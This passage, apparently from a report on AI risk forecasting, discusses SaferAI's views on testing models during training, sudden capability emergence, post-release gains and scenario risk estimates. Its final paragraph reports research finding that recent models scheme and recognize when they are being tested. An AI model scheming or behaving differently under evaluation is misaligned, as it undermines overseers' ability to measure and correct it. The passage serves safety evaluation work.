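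A developer could allow for this error by acting when the upper end of the forecast crosses the threshold. Sudden changes are harder to handle. SaferAI cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. An ability that develops this quickly could be absent from a model trained with a tenth of the planned computing power and fully present in the final one. The developer therefore still has to test during the run, which is why SaferAI welcomed OpenAI's plan to test at every doubling.

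The forecast also has to allow for improvements after training. SaferAI notes that better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods will probably make a model more capable within a year of its release than it was in any test. Forecasting a model's abilities also doesn't show how much harm to expect, so SaferAI wanted OpenAI to estimate the likelihood and severity of particular scenarios, such as an employee leaking a model that a terrorist then uses to create a new pathogen. SaferAI thinks even an estimate as rough as 0.1% to 1% would make the overall risk clearer.

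Forecasting probably works better for abilities than for tendencies such as deception. Developers can draw out an ability by fine-tuning a small model on the task, and measure gradual progress. Nanda and colleagues note that recent models scheme and recognize tests, which earlier models did not. A series of small models might therefore show no trend, and the developer would have to look for these tendencies in the large model while training it.
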